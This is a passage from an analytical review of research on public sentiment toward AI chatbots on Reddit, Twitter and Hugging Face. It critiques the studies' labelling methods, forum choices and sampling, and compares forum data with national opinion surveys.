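The first studies of ChatGPT, including the one by Koonchanok and colleagues, used Twitter, now X. *Powerful tool or too powerful?* (Ng and Chow, 2024) examined 4 million tweets from the chatbot's first three months. Two Reddit studies cover some of the same period. *The public attitude towards ChatGPT on reddit* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) searched the site for "GPT3", "GPT3.5" and "GPT4". *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used broader search terms, including "AI", and collected comments from 388 subreddits.

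Two later Reddit studies concern DeepSeek. *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* covers manually selected threads about ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Patel, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek*, analysed r/deepseek in the months after the R1 release.

Other studies focus on a single use of AI. *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era* (Wass, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes X posts from 2023 about AI in health care. *Public sentiment analysis and topic modeling regarding ChatGPT in mental health* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *LLM Use for Mental Health* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyze posts that mention both chatbots and mental health. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes discussions on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models.

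| Study | Platform and dates | Size | Labelling method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koonchanok and colleagues | Twitter, Dec 2022 to June 2023 | 314,645 tweets | Fine-tuned classifier | 35% positive, 46% neutral, 19% negative |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit, June 2020 to Aug 2023 | 23,733 posts and comments | VADER and TextBlob | 61.6% favourable |
| Qi and colleagues | Reddit, Nov 2022 to June 2023 | 33,912 comments | LLM annotator | Positive comments lead in five of the ten largest forums |
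| Cai and colleagues | r/ChatGPT, Dec 2022 to Aug 2023 | 18,315 posts | Classifier trained on product reviews | Negative most common, 50% by the last month |
| Wass and colleagues | X, Jan to Dec 2023 | 386,287 posts | LLM annotator | 65% positive, 25% neutral, 9% negative |
| Li and colleagues | Six platforms, Jan 2023 to Sept 2025 | 38,277 entries | LLM annotator | Average score from 0.722 to −0.569, depending on the condition |
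| *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* | Reddit, mostly early 2025 | 10,733 comments | VADER | 54% positive, 20% neutral, 26% negative |
| Patel and colleagues | r/deepseek, Jan to May 2025 | 46,649 posts and comments | VADER | 45% positive, 30% neutral, 25% negative |
| Pessianzadeh and colleagues | 39 subreddits, Nov 2022 to June 2025 | 230,576 posts | LLM annotator | 31% trust, 41% neither, 26% distrust, 1% both |
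| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | 20 subreddits, Oct 2022 to Dec 2025 | 185,181 posts | LLM annotator | 20% positive, 42% neutral, 38% negative |
| Liu and colleagues | Hugging Face, 38 models | 662 threads | Two people | 18 "like", 17 "dislike", the rest neutral |

### Why VADER finds so much praise

All three Reddit studies that used VADER found far more positive text than negative, while the Delft team's LLM annotator found the reverse. VADER's word list gives positive values to some words that are common on help forums. "Please" counts 1.3 and "help" 1.7, so "Please help, I can't see any of my old chats" scores

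3.0 / √(3.0² + 15) = 0.61

which is well into the positive range. "Like" counts 1.5, so "it writes like a robot" scores 0.36 and also becomes praise. Xu and colleagues list "like" among the twenty most common words in their data and take it as a sign that people appreciate ChatGPT.

Cleaning the text can make this worse. Both Xu and colleagues and Patel and colleagues removed stop words, which are very common words that carry little meaning alone, using the list in NLTK, a standard software library. That list includes "not", "no" and "but". If the teams ran VADER on the cleaned text, as their descriptions suggest, "not good" became "good" and its score went from −0.34 to 0.44. For their daily trend, Xu and colleagues also counted every score above zero as positive and everything else as negative, so a plain question with no words from VADER's word list counted as negative.

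Koonchanok and colleagues tested VADER and other classifiers on hand-labelled tweets about ChatGPT. VADER's recall, averaged over the three labels, was about 50%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The best classifier reached 68%, but it still overstated the positive share and understated the negative share, so their own result is probably somewhat too favourable to ChatGPT.

*Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* reports an accuracy of 97.7% for VADER, compared with 67.8% for TextBlob, a similar tool. The test used an existing set of labelled texts, and the paper doesn't explain where they came from or who labelled them. If VADER had helped to produce the labels, that would easily explain such a high result. The labelled texts were also not the 10,733 comments in the study, so VADER's accuracy on them gives little reason to trust the 54%.

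Some errors count against the chatbot. Patel and colleagues print three examples of posts that VADER labelled negative, and two seem to come from people who like DeepSeek. One complains that new users have overloaded the service and ruined it for everyone else. The other argues that if the American government bans DeepSeek from its phones, DeepSeek must be exactly what people need. The reverse error is just as easy to make, since a comment on r/deepseek saying "ChatGPT is better" gets a positive score. Comments that compared the two products were about 91% positive, but that figure doesn't show which product people preferred.

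The team reports no check against human labels and acknowledges that the tools may miss sarcasm. VADER also often labelled the forum's jokes and memes as negative. Because these errors could bias the result either way, the finding that r/deepseek was mostly positive should be checked against a hand-labelled sample before anyone relies on it.

### Who posts on each platform

*Academic discourse on ChatGPT in social sciences* summarises earlier research as finding mostly positive views on Twitter and more worry on Reddit. The table only partly supports this, because the VADER studies of Reddit found sentiment as positive as the Twitter studies did. The remaining studies do fit the pattern, and one likely reason is that companies and institutions use Twitter for promotion.

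In the health study by Wass and colleagues, the largest topic, at 16% of posts, was the technology industry, including direct marketing. Another 12% concerned conferences, research posts and similar announcements. Nearly all the posts in both groups were optimistic. An advertisement for a diagnostic tool is favourable to AI, but it isn't evidence that patients or doctors like the tool. Koonchanok and colleagues removed many advertisements and the most active 1% of accounts before counting, which may be one reason their positive share was so much lower.

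The low negative share in the health study, 9% of all labelled posts, is also less certain than it looks. The team tested its annotator, GPT-3.5, on 150 posts, 50 from each class, and got a weighted F1 of 0.71. If the model wrongly labelled 5% of the posts that weren't negative as negative, about half of that 9% would be mistakes. OpenAI's content rules also stopped the model from labelling several thousand explicit posts, so their sentiment is unknown.

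Wass and colleagues also compared regions. Posts were 74% positive in the World Health Organization's Eastern Mediterranean region, 68% in South-East Asia, 65% in the Americas and 60% in the Western Pacific. The differences are statistically significant, but the team collected only English posts, and about 40% came from users who gave no location. In the Eastern Mediterranean region, 27% of posts were about the technology industry. People there who write about health AI in English may well be more likely than others in the region to work in that industry, so the regional ranking partly reflects who chooses to post in English.

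Forums within Reddit differ almost as much as platforms do. In the Qi study, positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/singularity, r/wallstreetbets and a general AI forum. Negative comments were more common on r/technology, r/Futurology, r/artificial, r/aiwars and r/slatestarcodex. The choice of forums could therefore determine whether a study found that Reddit approved of AI.

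Qi and colleagues also concluded that technical communities are more polarised than others. They based this on LIWC, a program that calculates what percentage of a text's words belong to categories such as positive emotion, and not on their sentiment labels, which matched human labels with an F1 of 0.7 on 200 comments. They used 18,764 comments from the ten largest forums, seven of them technical. The share of positive emotion words was 0.056 percentage points higher in the technical forums than in the other three, and the share of negative emotion words was 0.102 points higher.

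These differences are tiny, equal to one extra positive word in about 1,800 and one extra negative word in about 1,000. The positive difference is barely twice its standard error and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the study's six comparisons. One of the seven technical forums, r/aiwars, is meant for arguing about AI, and its 1,227 comments came from only 249 people. The choice of forums may therefore have produced some of the polarisation.

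Almost nobody on Hugging Face seems to express an opinion. Liu and colleagues gave each thread one or more topic labels, 781 in total, and marked the author's attitude to each topic. Only 35 of the 781 were "like" or "dislike". The two labellers agreed well (kappa 0.83), but they used a strict rule that kept a topic neutral unless someone explicitly stated a like or dislike.

This rule leaves out many complaints. The team found 53 mentions of output that failed to meet expectations, such as faces that changed when a model edited a photograph. The Delft rules count a reported bad experience as negative, so they would put many of these mentions in that category. Of the 35 explicit opinions, 21 were general remarks about a model, and 17 of those were "like". The other 14 were about specific topics, and 13 of those were "dislike". People seem to praise a model in general terms and criticise specific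 things about it, although 35 opinions are too few to be sure.

### Mental health, where the topic decides the tone

The two mental health studies show how a change in the mix of posts can look like a change in opinion. Cai and colleagues searched r/ChatGPT for words such as "therapy", "counseling" and "mental health". Positive posts were the most common until March 2023, and negative posts were from April. In August, the last month, 49.94% of posts were negative, the highest share in the study. (The paper gives some of these dates as 2024, but its data end in August 2023.) Cai and colleagues suggest that users were becoming dissatisfied with ChatGPT for mental health.

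The team used a classifier trained on product reviews rated from one to five stars. They counted one or two stars as negative, three as neutral and four or five as positive. Neutral was the rarest label, as one would expect from a classifier trained to predict ratings. The classifier matched human labels on 82 of 100 test posts, which is reasonably good.

The larger problem is that a negative post was not necessarily negative about ChatGPT. In one of the paper's examples, a person advises someone else to stop playing a game and spend the time elsewhere. Both the program and the human labeller classified the post as negative, though it expresses no opinion of ChatGPT. The main topics of the negative posts included the fear that powerful AI could become as easy to get as a gun, and the effects of AI under capitalism. The study therefore shows that posts containing these search words became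 gloomier, but it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT was disappointing people who used it for support.

Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking GPT-4.1-mini to record the chatbot, the mental health condition and the effect that the poster attributed to using the chatbot. Average sentiment was 0.722 in posts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), 0.557 for autism, about 0.36 for anxiety and depression, and −0.569 for schizophrenia-spectrum conditions. Posts about ADHD typically describe a chatbot that helps someone organise tasks and get through the day. Posts about schizophrenia describe confusion, fear, or a chatbot that seemed to confirm a delusion.

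A single average for "mental health" would therefore depend mostly on which conditions people were writing about. If ADHD posts fell from 50% to 40% of the collection and schizophrenia posts rose from 2% to 12%, with nothing else changing, the overall average would drop by

0.10 × (0.722 + 0.569) = 0.13

even if everybody's experience stayed the same.

The team found that average sentiment had been falling since early 2025. A change in which conditions people posted about is unlikely to explain the decline, because posts about ADHD and autism, the two conditions with the highest scores, were growing fastest, which should have raised the average. People were probably writing more critically about at least some of the conditions.

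The negative score for schizophrenia (−0.569) measures how people on social media write about chatbots and schizophrenia, and patients' average experience could be better or worse. The search required only that a post mention a chatbot and a condition, so it would also have found people commenting on news reports about chatbots and delusions. Many of these people would not have schizophrenia themselves. Posts about schizophrenia were also strongly associated with doubts about whether a chatbot can give sound medical help, a subject that people without the condition readily comment on.

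Li and colleagues also ranked the chatbots. Llama came first with 0.613, followed by Gemini with 0.504, while GPT scored 0.381. Llama appeared in few posts, and these were mainly about ADHD and autism. A chatbot mentioned only in such posts would score between 0.557 and 0.722 regardless of its quality, and Llama's score falls in that range.

The team's validation doesn't settle these questions. Two researchers marked 162 of the model's labels right or wrong. Their agreement on the sentiment labels was high (0.93), but both could see the model's answers, which may have swayed them.

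### Why the Delft and Drexel results differ

The two largest Reddit studies both used LLM annotators, and their collection periods overlap by more than two and a half years. In the Delft study, negative posts outnumber positive ones by 38% to 20%. In the Drexel study, trust is slightly more common than distrust, at 31% to 26%.

In the Delft study 58% of posts express an attitude, and in the Drexel study 59% do, but the studies differ in how those posts divide. Among posts that are neither neutral nor mixed, 66% are negative in the Delft study and 46% are distrustful in the Drexel one. Differences in dates, forums, filters, labelling errors and the measure itself could all contribute to this 20-point gap.

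The Delft data run six months longer than the Drexel data and include the unpopular GPT-5 release. The windows around GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 contain 26,752 posts, or 14% of the Delft totals, nearly all written after the Drexel data end. If 46% of these posts were negative and 21% positive, like posts about OpenAI's models in late 2025, leaving them out would lower the 66% by less than one point.

**Forums.** The Drexel team included general forums such as r/Entrepreneur, but about 55% of the posts in its preprint came from r/ChatGPT. The Delft study also drew mainly on r/ChatGPT, together with r/OpenAI. If the r/ChatGPT posts in the Drexel study were as negative as the Delft average of 66%, the Drexel total of 46% would require that only about 22% of the posts with an opinion on the other forums expressed distrust. That is hard to believe of such a varied group, so the choice of forums probably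 explains only part of the gap.

**Filters.** The Delft team dropped posts that named several models, as well as posts about AI in general that named none, while the Drexel team kept both kinds. A comparison usually praises at least one product, so dropping comparisons probably removed some praise. Many of the general posts are probably worried ones, so dropping them would have had the opposite effect on measured sentiment. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

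Labelling errors would have to lean heavily towards one attitude to produce the gap between the Delft and Drexel results. Correcting the Delft totals for the program's known mistakes gives about 31% negative and 16% positive, which is still a 66 to 34 split between negative and positive. The Drexel program seldom mistook trust for distrust.

The results most likely differ because the Delft study measured sentiment and the Drexel study measured trust. A post saying "ChatGPT Plus isn't worth the money since they cut the limits" is negative under the Delft rules, but a Drexel labeller could reasonably choose "neither" because it doesn't mention whether the answers are reliable. A post saying "I'm moving all my notes to Gemini this weekend" suggests trust, because the writer is about to rely on the chatbot, but it is neutral under the Delft rules because the writer hasn't reported an experience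 yet. Complaints about price, limits and outages therefore add to the negative share but not necessarily to distrust, and confident plans add to trust but not to the positive share.

The teams could test this explanation by running each other's published instructions on their own posts. The results in the table are invented. They show how many of the posts that express an attitude are negative or distrustful, as a share.

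| | Delft instructions | Drexel instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Delft posts** | 66% | 50% |
| **Drexel posts** | 61% | 46% |

In this example, changing the instructions moves the share by 15 or 16 points, and changing the posts moves it by only 4 or 5, so most of the gap would come from the measure. Both teams would have to use the same language model for the test, since a different model can also change the labels. They wouldn't need to exchange posts, which Reddit's rules restrict.

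### Findings that recur and findings that don't

The best-supported finding is that people write favourably about what chatbots do for them and unfavourably about what AI may do to society. On Twitter, Koonchanok and colleagues found mostly positive tweets about education, writing and marketing, and mostly negative ones about jobs and cybersecurity. On Reddit, Qi and colleagues found more praise than criticism in comments about prompts and applications, but more criticism than praise in those about art and job losses. In the health study, 92% of the posts that took a position on usefulness were favourable, compared with 67% of those on privacy. In the Drexel study, competence was the most common dimension of trust. Four teams found this pattern across two platforms, although two of them, Qi and colleagues and Wass and colleagues, labelled sentiment with the same model, GPT-3.5.

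But part of the pattern may come from measuring tone instead of stance, since a post about unemployment sounds gloomy even if its author likes ChatGPT.

Studies using different methods have also found growing negativity on Reddit. Cai and colleagues found it in 2023 with a classifier trained on reviews, and the Delft team found it for OpenAI's models up to late 2025 with a large language model. Li and colleagues also found sentiment declining across six platforms. On Twitter, though, the negative share fell from 22% in December 2022 to 14% in June 2023. Several of these results may reflect changes in who posts and what they post about as much as changes of opinion. In the Drexel study, by comparison, the shares of trust and distrust stayed within fairly narrow ranges in most months.

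Several prominent results each rest on a single method. The 61.6% favourable share on Reddit and the positive reception of DeepSeek both come from VADER, whose accuracy on those posts was not convincingly checked. The finding that technical communities are more polarised depends on very small differences in word counts. The regional ranking for health AI comes from one language model applied to English posts on one platform.

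Studies disagree most about how the chatbots rank, and published figures support several different ones as the best liked. Claude ranks last in app-store reviews but above OpenAI's models on Reddit. Llama ranks first in posts about mental health, probably because of the conditions its users mention.

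## How far forum users stand for the public

Even a study that labelled every post correctly would describe only the posts. Posts come from people who use the forum and have a reason to write on a given day, and they may not match what those people think. Most of the public never posts, and those who do aren't a random sample.

### Who uses Reddit

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, regularly asks adults which social media they use. In its 2026 survey of 5,511 people, 25% said they ever use Reddit. The table compares this with the 2021 figures in Pew's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*.

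| Share who ever use Reddit | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 18% | 25% |
| Men | 23% | 27% |
| Women | 12% | 23% |
| Aged 18–29 | 36% | 40% |
| Aged 30–49 | 22% | 35% |
| Aged 50–64 | 10% | 18% |
| Aged 65 and over | 3% | 6% |
| High school or less | 9% | 12% |
| Some college | 20% | 27% |
| College graduates | 26% | 36% |

Reddit's American users are much younger and better educated than Americans in general. They are also richer and lean Democratic. In 2026, 36% of adults in households earning at least $100,000 used the site, compared with 16% of those in households earning under $30,000. The site was used by 32% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans.

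Women's use has nearly doubled since 2021 in Pew's surveys, and men now make up about 53% of American users instead of about 65%. Some of the growth may come from a change of method, because Pew interviewed everyone by telephone in 2021 and has since added web and paper questionnaires. The shift toward women should have little effect on long trends. If women were ten percentage points more negative about chatbots than men, it would add only about 1.2 points to a forum's negative share.

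Even estimates of how many Americans use Reddit depend on how a pollster finds people. Pew's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) put the share at 26%. Pew's contractor mailed invitations with $2 enclosed to 18,800 randomly drawn addresses, then sent reminders and a paper questionnaire with $5 to households that didn't answer. The survey had 5,022 participants, a response rate of 29%. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put the share at 45% the same summer. Verasight recruited part of its panel through online targeting, which probably reaches people who use more websites than average.

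### Who posts, and why

Forum users mostly read rather than post, and those who visit often already differ from the rest. The polling company Morning Consult found that 63% of people who use Reddit at least several times a week are men, compared with the 53% implied by Pew's figures for all users.

Only a tiny share of chatbot users write about chatbots on forums. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, which is more than 110 million people. The Delft collection holds 455,045 posts from r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI over three years. Even if a different American had written each post, the posters would make up only about one in 250 American ChatGPT users. The true share must be much smaller, because many posters live in other countries and some post repeatedly.

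A small group could still give the right answer if its members were typical, but chatbot forums attract fans and people with a problem more than the mildly satisfied. A simple formula shows how strongly this can distort a total. Say that a share *u* of a chatbot's users are unhappy and the rest are content, and that an unhappy user is *r* times as likely to post as a content one. Then

share of posts that are unhappy = r × u / (r × u + 1 − u)

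If 20% of users are unhappy and they post three times as readily, 43% of the posts will be complaints.

### Whether a post gives its author's settled view

The clearest evidence on how well posts match their authors' views comes from Twitter. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared people's tweets with their own answers to the COVID States Project, an online survey of about 20,000 Americans per round. Of those who took part, 14% volunteered a Twitter username. The team removed obviously false names and accounts with more than 100,000 followers, which left 15,160 accounts. Only 7,943 of these, or 52.4%, had sent even one tweet, so any study of tweets would miss nearly half of the account holders.

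The comparison covered four topics from 2020: Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and Covid-19 vaccines. The team used the survey answers to class each person as for, against or neutral. On vaccines, for example, people counted as for if they had been vaccinated or were extremely likely to be, against if they were extremely unlikely to be, and neutral otherwise. The researchers then drew 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people, balancing the sample between the three positions and between frequent and occasional tweeters. Five of the researchers labelled the tweets without knowing the tweeters' survey answers.

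Definite views were mostly easy to recognise from a tweet. The labellers' judgments nearly always matched the survey answers of people who opposed Trump, supported masks or vaccines, or felt strongly either way about lockdowns. But they almost never recognised neutral views. Recall for these was close to zero on all four subjects, although 44% of respondents were neutral on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns.

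Part of that failure comes from the procedure. The team left out tweets that a labeller had no confidence in classifying, and labellers used "neutral" mainly for tweets that showed no sign of a view. Timing also contributed. Most of the survey answers about masks date from May and June 2020, when the evidence was still changing, while most of the tweets came from July onwards, after masks had become a partisan issue. People who were undecided in the survey may well have chosen a side before they tweeted. Joseph and colleagues conclude that people seem to tweet about a subject only once they have made up their minds.

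About 30% of the people whose tweets looked favourable to masks or vaccines had answered the survey unfavourably, and about 25% of those whose tweets looked opposed to Trump had supported him. Mismatches in the other direction were rare. The 30% figure is higher than it would be in an ordinary collection of tweets, because the team deliberately included about as many opponents as supporters. With the survey's own mix, in which supporters of vaccines outnumbered opponents by three to one, it would be nearer 12%.

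Some of these people had changed their minds, such as those who resisted the vaccine in summer and tweeted about their injection in winter. But changes of mind can't be the whole explanation, because two survey answers by the same person agreed far more often than a survey answer and a tweet did, even when the same length of time separated them. Joseph and colleagues suspect that people hold back opinions that are unwelcome on Twitter, where users lean left.

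Chatbots are a less partisan subject than masks were, and Reddit's usernames hide people's identities better, so the pressure to conform may be weaker there. But people on a forum for one product have their own loyalties, and their tone can mislead, as it did in some lockdown tweets by parents who were exhausted by homeschooling but often supported the lockdown.

The missing neutral people matter more for chatbot studies. In a Pew survey of June 2026, 37% of American adults were equally concerned and excited about AI, and a forum study has no count of people with such mixed feelings. In the Delft study 42% of posts were neutral, but that figure is unrelated to the survey's because the neutral posts are largely questions, links and announcements.

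### Tweets and opinion polls

Researchers have tried for more than fifteen years to replace polls with social media. O'Connor and colleagues found a relationship between tweets containing "jobs" and consumer confidence, but other researchers found that it disappeared after about 2011.

In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* (2019), Frederick Conrad and colleagues tried to reproduce the earlier agreement between tweets and surveys. They separated tweets about employment from other tweets containing the word "jobs", replaced the word lists with newer software, and calculated the daily score in several ways. None of this strengthened the relationship in the old data or the new. Small decisions, such as how many days to average over and how far to shift one series against the other, changed the result considerably. They found no evidence that the original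 agreement had been more than chance.

A chatbot study can easily repeat one weakness of the early success. Two lines that each drift up or down for a year often appear to move together, and a researcher who can choose the smoothing and the delay can usually make them fit better. Agreement over a single period is therefore weak evidence, and becomes convincing only if the two lines still agree the following year with the method unchanged.

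Later work made more modest claims. Joseph and colleagues summarise the research on national totals as showing that surveys and social media are useful in different ways.

### What the surveys of 2026 measured

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compiled five American surveys about AI that used probability samples, in which researchers choose people at random and nobody can volunteer. He left out polls that anyone can join, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3% when it put the question to a random panel. Forum users also decide for themselves whether to take part.

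All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI. The table shows results from four of them and from the Pew survey of chatbot use. The wording of the first question comes from Pew Research Center (2026), the forecast for the country from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, and the unfavourable figure for Gallup's survey from Semafor.

| What people judged in 2026 | Favourable | Unfavourable |
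|---|---|---|
| More use of AI in daily life (Pew, June) | 9% | 52% |
| Whether AI does more good or harm (Gallup, May) | 9% | nearly 40% |
| Whether AI will do more good or harm (Quinnipiac, March) | 34% | 55% |
| AI's effect on the country over ten years (Annenberg, June and July) | 17% | 42% |
| AI's effect on society over 20 years (Pew, February) | 16% | 40% |
| AI's effect on them personally over 20 years (Pew, February) | 23% | 31% |
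| What chatbots do to their creativity (Pew, February) | 21% | 11% |
| What chatbots do to how informed they are (Pew, February) | 28% | 5% |
| What chatbots do to their productivity (Pew, February) | 30% | 5% |

The answers turn from unfavourable to favourable as the questions move from society to the respondent's own use. The last five rows come from the same 5,119 people in the same week, so different samples can't explain the change. The last three rows leave out the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots. Among those who do, about six in ten said chatbots help their productivity.

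Pollsters have good reason to ask mostly about society, since their questions have to make sense to people who have never used a chatbot. The survey researcher Eileen Yam told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that her team avoids technical terms and asks about general attitudes. Even so, about a fifth of people answer some questions by saying they aren't sure.

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. When Pew asked a similar question in February and also offered "not sure", 63% chose too quickly, 19% the right pace and 2% too slowly. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was almost the same in both polls, but the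 shares for the other answers depended on the options.

Set beside these results, the Delft totals of 38% negative and 20% positive posts seem to agree with the surveys. That agreement is misleading, because the posts judge a product and most of the survey questions don't. The nearest survey question is the one about productivity, and on it users are strongly favourable. If the forum and that question measured the same attitude, unhappy users would have to be

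(38/20) / (5/30) ≈ 11

times as likely to post as happy ones. The real ratio is probably lower, since a person can find a chatbot useful and still complain about its price, and people who gave up on chatbots aren't among the survey's users. But the calculation shows how far a forum total may lie from what ordinary users would say.

Trends in online posts and in surveys can also differ. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of adults more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. During the first half of 2023, however, the negative share of tweets about ChatGPT fell. Both results may be right, because people can enjoy a new tool and still worry about where it leads.

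*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in Switzerland. The researchers surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and again in mid-2023, and the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" in decisions that affect people rose from 23% to 30%.

Surveys don't always agree about trends. Gallup found that American attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults, while Pew found little change. Researchers who compare a forum's trend with survey data should choose the survey before looking at the results.

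Which country a poll covers matters as much as what it asks. In *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, Chalfant (2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. An English-language forum has users from several countries in unknown proportions, so an American survey is only a partial check on the opinions found there.

### Reweighting by age

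Pollsters correct for groups that are over-represented by giving each person a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Survey researchers usually weight their samples by age, sex, education and several other characteristics together. In a procedure called raking, a computer adjusts the weights to match the census on one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match.

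About 20% of American adults are under 30, 33% are 30 to 49, and 47% are 50 or older. Multiplying each group's share by Pew's rate of Reddit use for that group gives the age mix of the site's American users. The last column shows the share of each age group that told Pew in February that AI will have a negative effect on society.

| Age | Share of adults | Share of Reddit users | Weight | Expect a negative effect |
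|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 31.7% | 0.63 | 48% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 45.7% | 0.72 | 39% |
| 50 and over | 47% | 22.6% | 2.08 | 37% |

If Reddit users thought exactly like other people of their age, a random sample of them would give

0.317 × 48% + 0.457 × 39% + 0.226 × 37% = 41.4%

With the weights, the same answers give

0.20 × 48% + 0.33 × 39% + 0.47 × 37% = 39.9%

which matches the 40% that Pew found among all adults. Reddit's users are far younger than the public, and yet the error was only 1.5 points, because the age groups don't differ much on this question. The young are both the heaviest users of chatbots and the most pessimistic about AI.

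The example worked because it left out the main problem, which is that people who post about chatbots probably don't think like others their age. A 60-year-old who posts about them on Reddit is probably keener on the technology than most 60-year-olds. Suppose that 50% of the youngest posters, 40% of the middle group and 25% of the oldest expected a negative effect. The unweighted total would be 39.8%, which is almost exactly right, but by luck. Reweighting would lower it to 35% because it gives more weight to the unusual older posters.

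Weighting users' posts also can't reveal the opinions of the half of American adults who don't use chatbots. Small groups can make weighted results unreliable too. A sample of 200 American Reddit users would include about 11 people aged 65 or over. Each would need a weight of about 4.2, so two or three odd answers could noticeably change the result.

Forum studies usually can't compare their users with the public by age or sex, because posts don't include that information. Guessing it from the text adds errors. A team could invite forum members to fill in a questionnaire, but those who accepted would be volunteers from a group that had already chosen to join the forum. In the Twitter study, after all, 86% of the people surveyed didn't supply a username.

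### What forum posts can show that surveys can't

The best argument for forum data is that a few attentive people notice problems, whether or not forums resemble the public. When faults in Claude degraded its answers in 2025 and again in 2026, users complained before Anthropic had explained the cause. A poll of 1,500 random Americans at the time would have reached about 90 Claude users, many of whom had not asked it anything demanding.

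Forums often reveal faults early, but not necessarily changes in opinion. In the Twitter study, undecided people showed up in the surveys first, and the tweets followed when events made the subject pressing. A forum is a good place for a company to check whether an update broke something, but a change in how people feel about AI in general may show up sooner in a survey.

Forum users also raise subjects that pollsters haven't thought to ask about. Few pollsters would have written a question about grief over the withdrawal of a language model before August 2025, when it became one of the main complaints after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Once researchers find such a reaction on forums, they can survey a random sample to estimate how common it is.

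Forums also include many people whom surveys reach only in small numbers. Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of American adults use Claude and 4% use chatbots for companionship, or about 307 and 205 people in their sample of 5,119. A result for the companionship group would have a margin of error of at least ±7 points, and dividing the group by product would leave very few people in each part. Lee and colleagues had 41,867 posts and comments from a single forum for people with AI companions. The people who post there aren't typical of all companion users, but they describe their experience in more detail than a questionnaire would capture.

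Forum discussion is uneven across products. Copilot has nearly three times as many American users as Claude (17% against 6%), but no forum of its own in the Delft collection. Many people probably use Copilot because their employer provides it, and have little reason to discuss it outside work.

### When a trend is informative and a level isn't

Forum posts show the direction of a trend in opinion if unhappy users' readiness to post, relative to that of content users, stays the same. Suppose unhappy users post three times as readily as content ones, as before. If their share of users rises from 20% to 30%, their share of posts rises from 43% to 56%. Both levels are far too high, and the rise is 13 points instead of 10, but the direction is right. If their share of users stays at 20% but they become four times as ready to post as content users, their share of posts rises from 43% to 50%, although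 nobody's opinion has changed.

A trend is therefore informative only if people's reasons for posting, and how the forum treats their posts, stay roughly the same. This is a reasonable assumption over a few quiet months on one forum, if the numbers of posts and authors are steady and the moderators add no new rules. The assumption is poor in the weeks around a release, when newcomers arrive, and over several years, when the users, the products and the share of machine-written posts all change.

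Comparing two products on the same site helps because some distortions affect both. Between 2023 and 2025, the negative share on Reddit rose for OpenAI and fell for Anthropic. If Reddit's users had become more critical in general, it should have risen for both. A general change in the site therefore can't account for both trends, though a change in one product's own audience could still explain the difference.

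A second source with a different audience is a stronger check. If complaints about a chatbot rise in app-store reviews and on a forum in the same month, a quirk of either group is unlikely to be the cause. If they rise only on the forum, the team should first check the forum for new rules, a popular thread that others are imitating, or a handful of busy accounts.

The most direct test is to ask a random sample of a chatbot's users, twice, whether they are satisfied. Imagine that in January 20% say they are unhappy, while 43% of the forum's opinionated posts are. The ratio between unhappy and content users' readiness to post is then

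r = (0.43/0.57) / (0.20/0.80) ≈ 3

If a second survey in December finds 25% unhappy and the forum stands at 50%, the odds ratio is still 3, and the team has some reason to use the forum to estimate what happened in the months between. If the survey still finds 20% with the forum at 50%, the ratio has risen to 4 and the forum's trend was false. Each survey needs a few hundred users of the product and one or two questions. The ratio needs checking again every year, because the tweets about jobs also seemed to follow the polls at first.

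## What developers and policymakers can learn from the results

Companies usually count complaints about their chatbots to decide whether to change something, while ministries want to know whether there is cause for concern. Forum posts help much more with some of these questions than with others.

| Question | What forum posts contribute | What else the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| What are people on r/ClaudeAI complaining about this week? | The answer | Nothing |
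| Did r/ChatGPT become angrier after an update? | The answer | A check of the labels in both periods |
| Has the chatbot got worse? | A reason to look, and examples | Tests on fixed tasks, error logs |
| How many users want the old model back? | Their reasons | Usage figures or a survey |
| Is the chatbot's medical advice safe? | Almost nothing | Doctors who mark its answers |
| What do people who rarely go online think of AI? | Nothing | Interviews or a postal survey |

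The top two questions are about the forum itself, so a careful study of its posts can answer them. Forum members see only a small part of the facts needed to tell whether the chatbot has got worse or how many users want a change. Forum posts can't answer the bottom two questions, because someone who asks a chatbot about a drug can tell that the answer was slow or rude but often can't tell that it was wrong, and people who rarely go online don't post.

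Companies hold the extra evidence for the middle two questions and sometimes publish it. OpenAI and Anthropic have done so after users complained loudly.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

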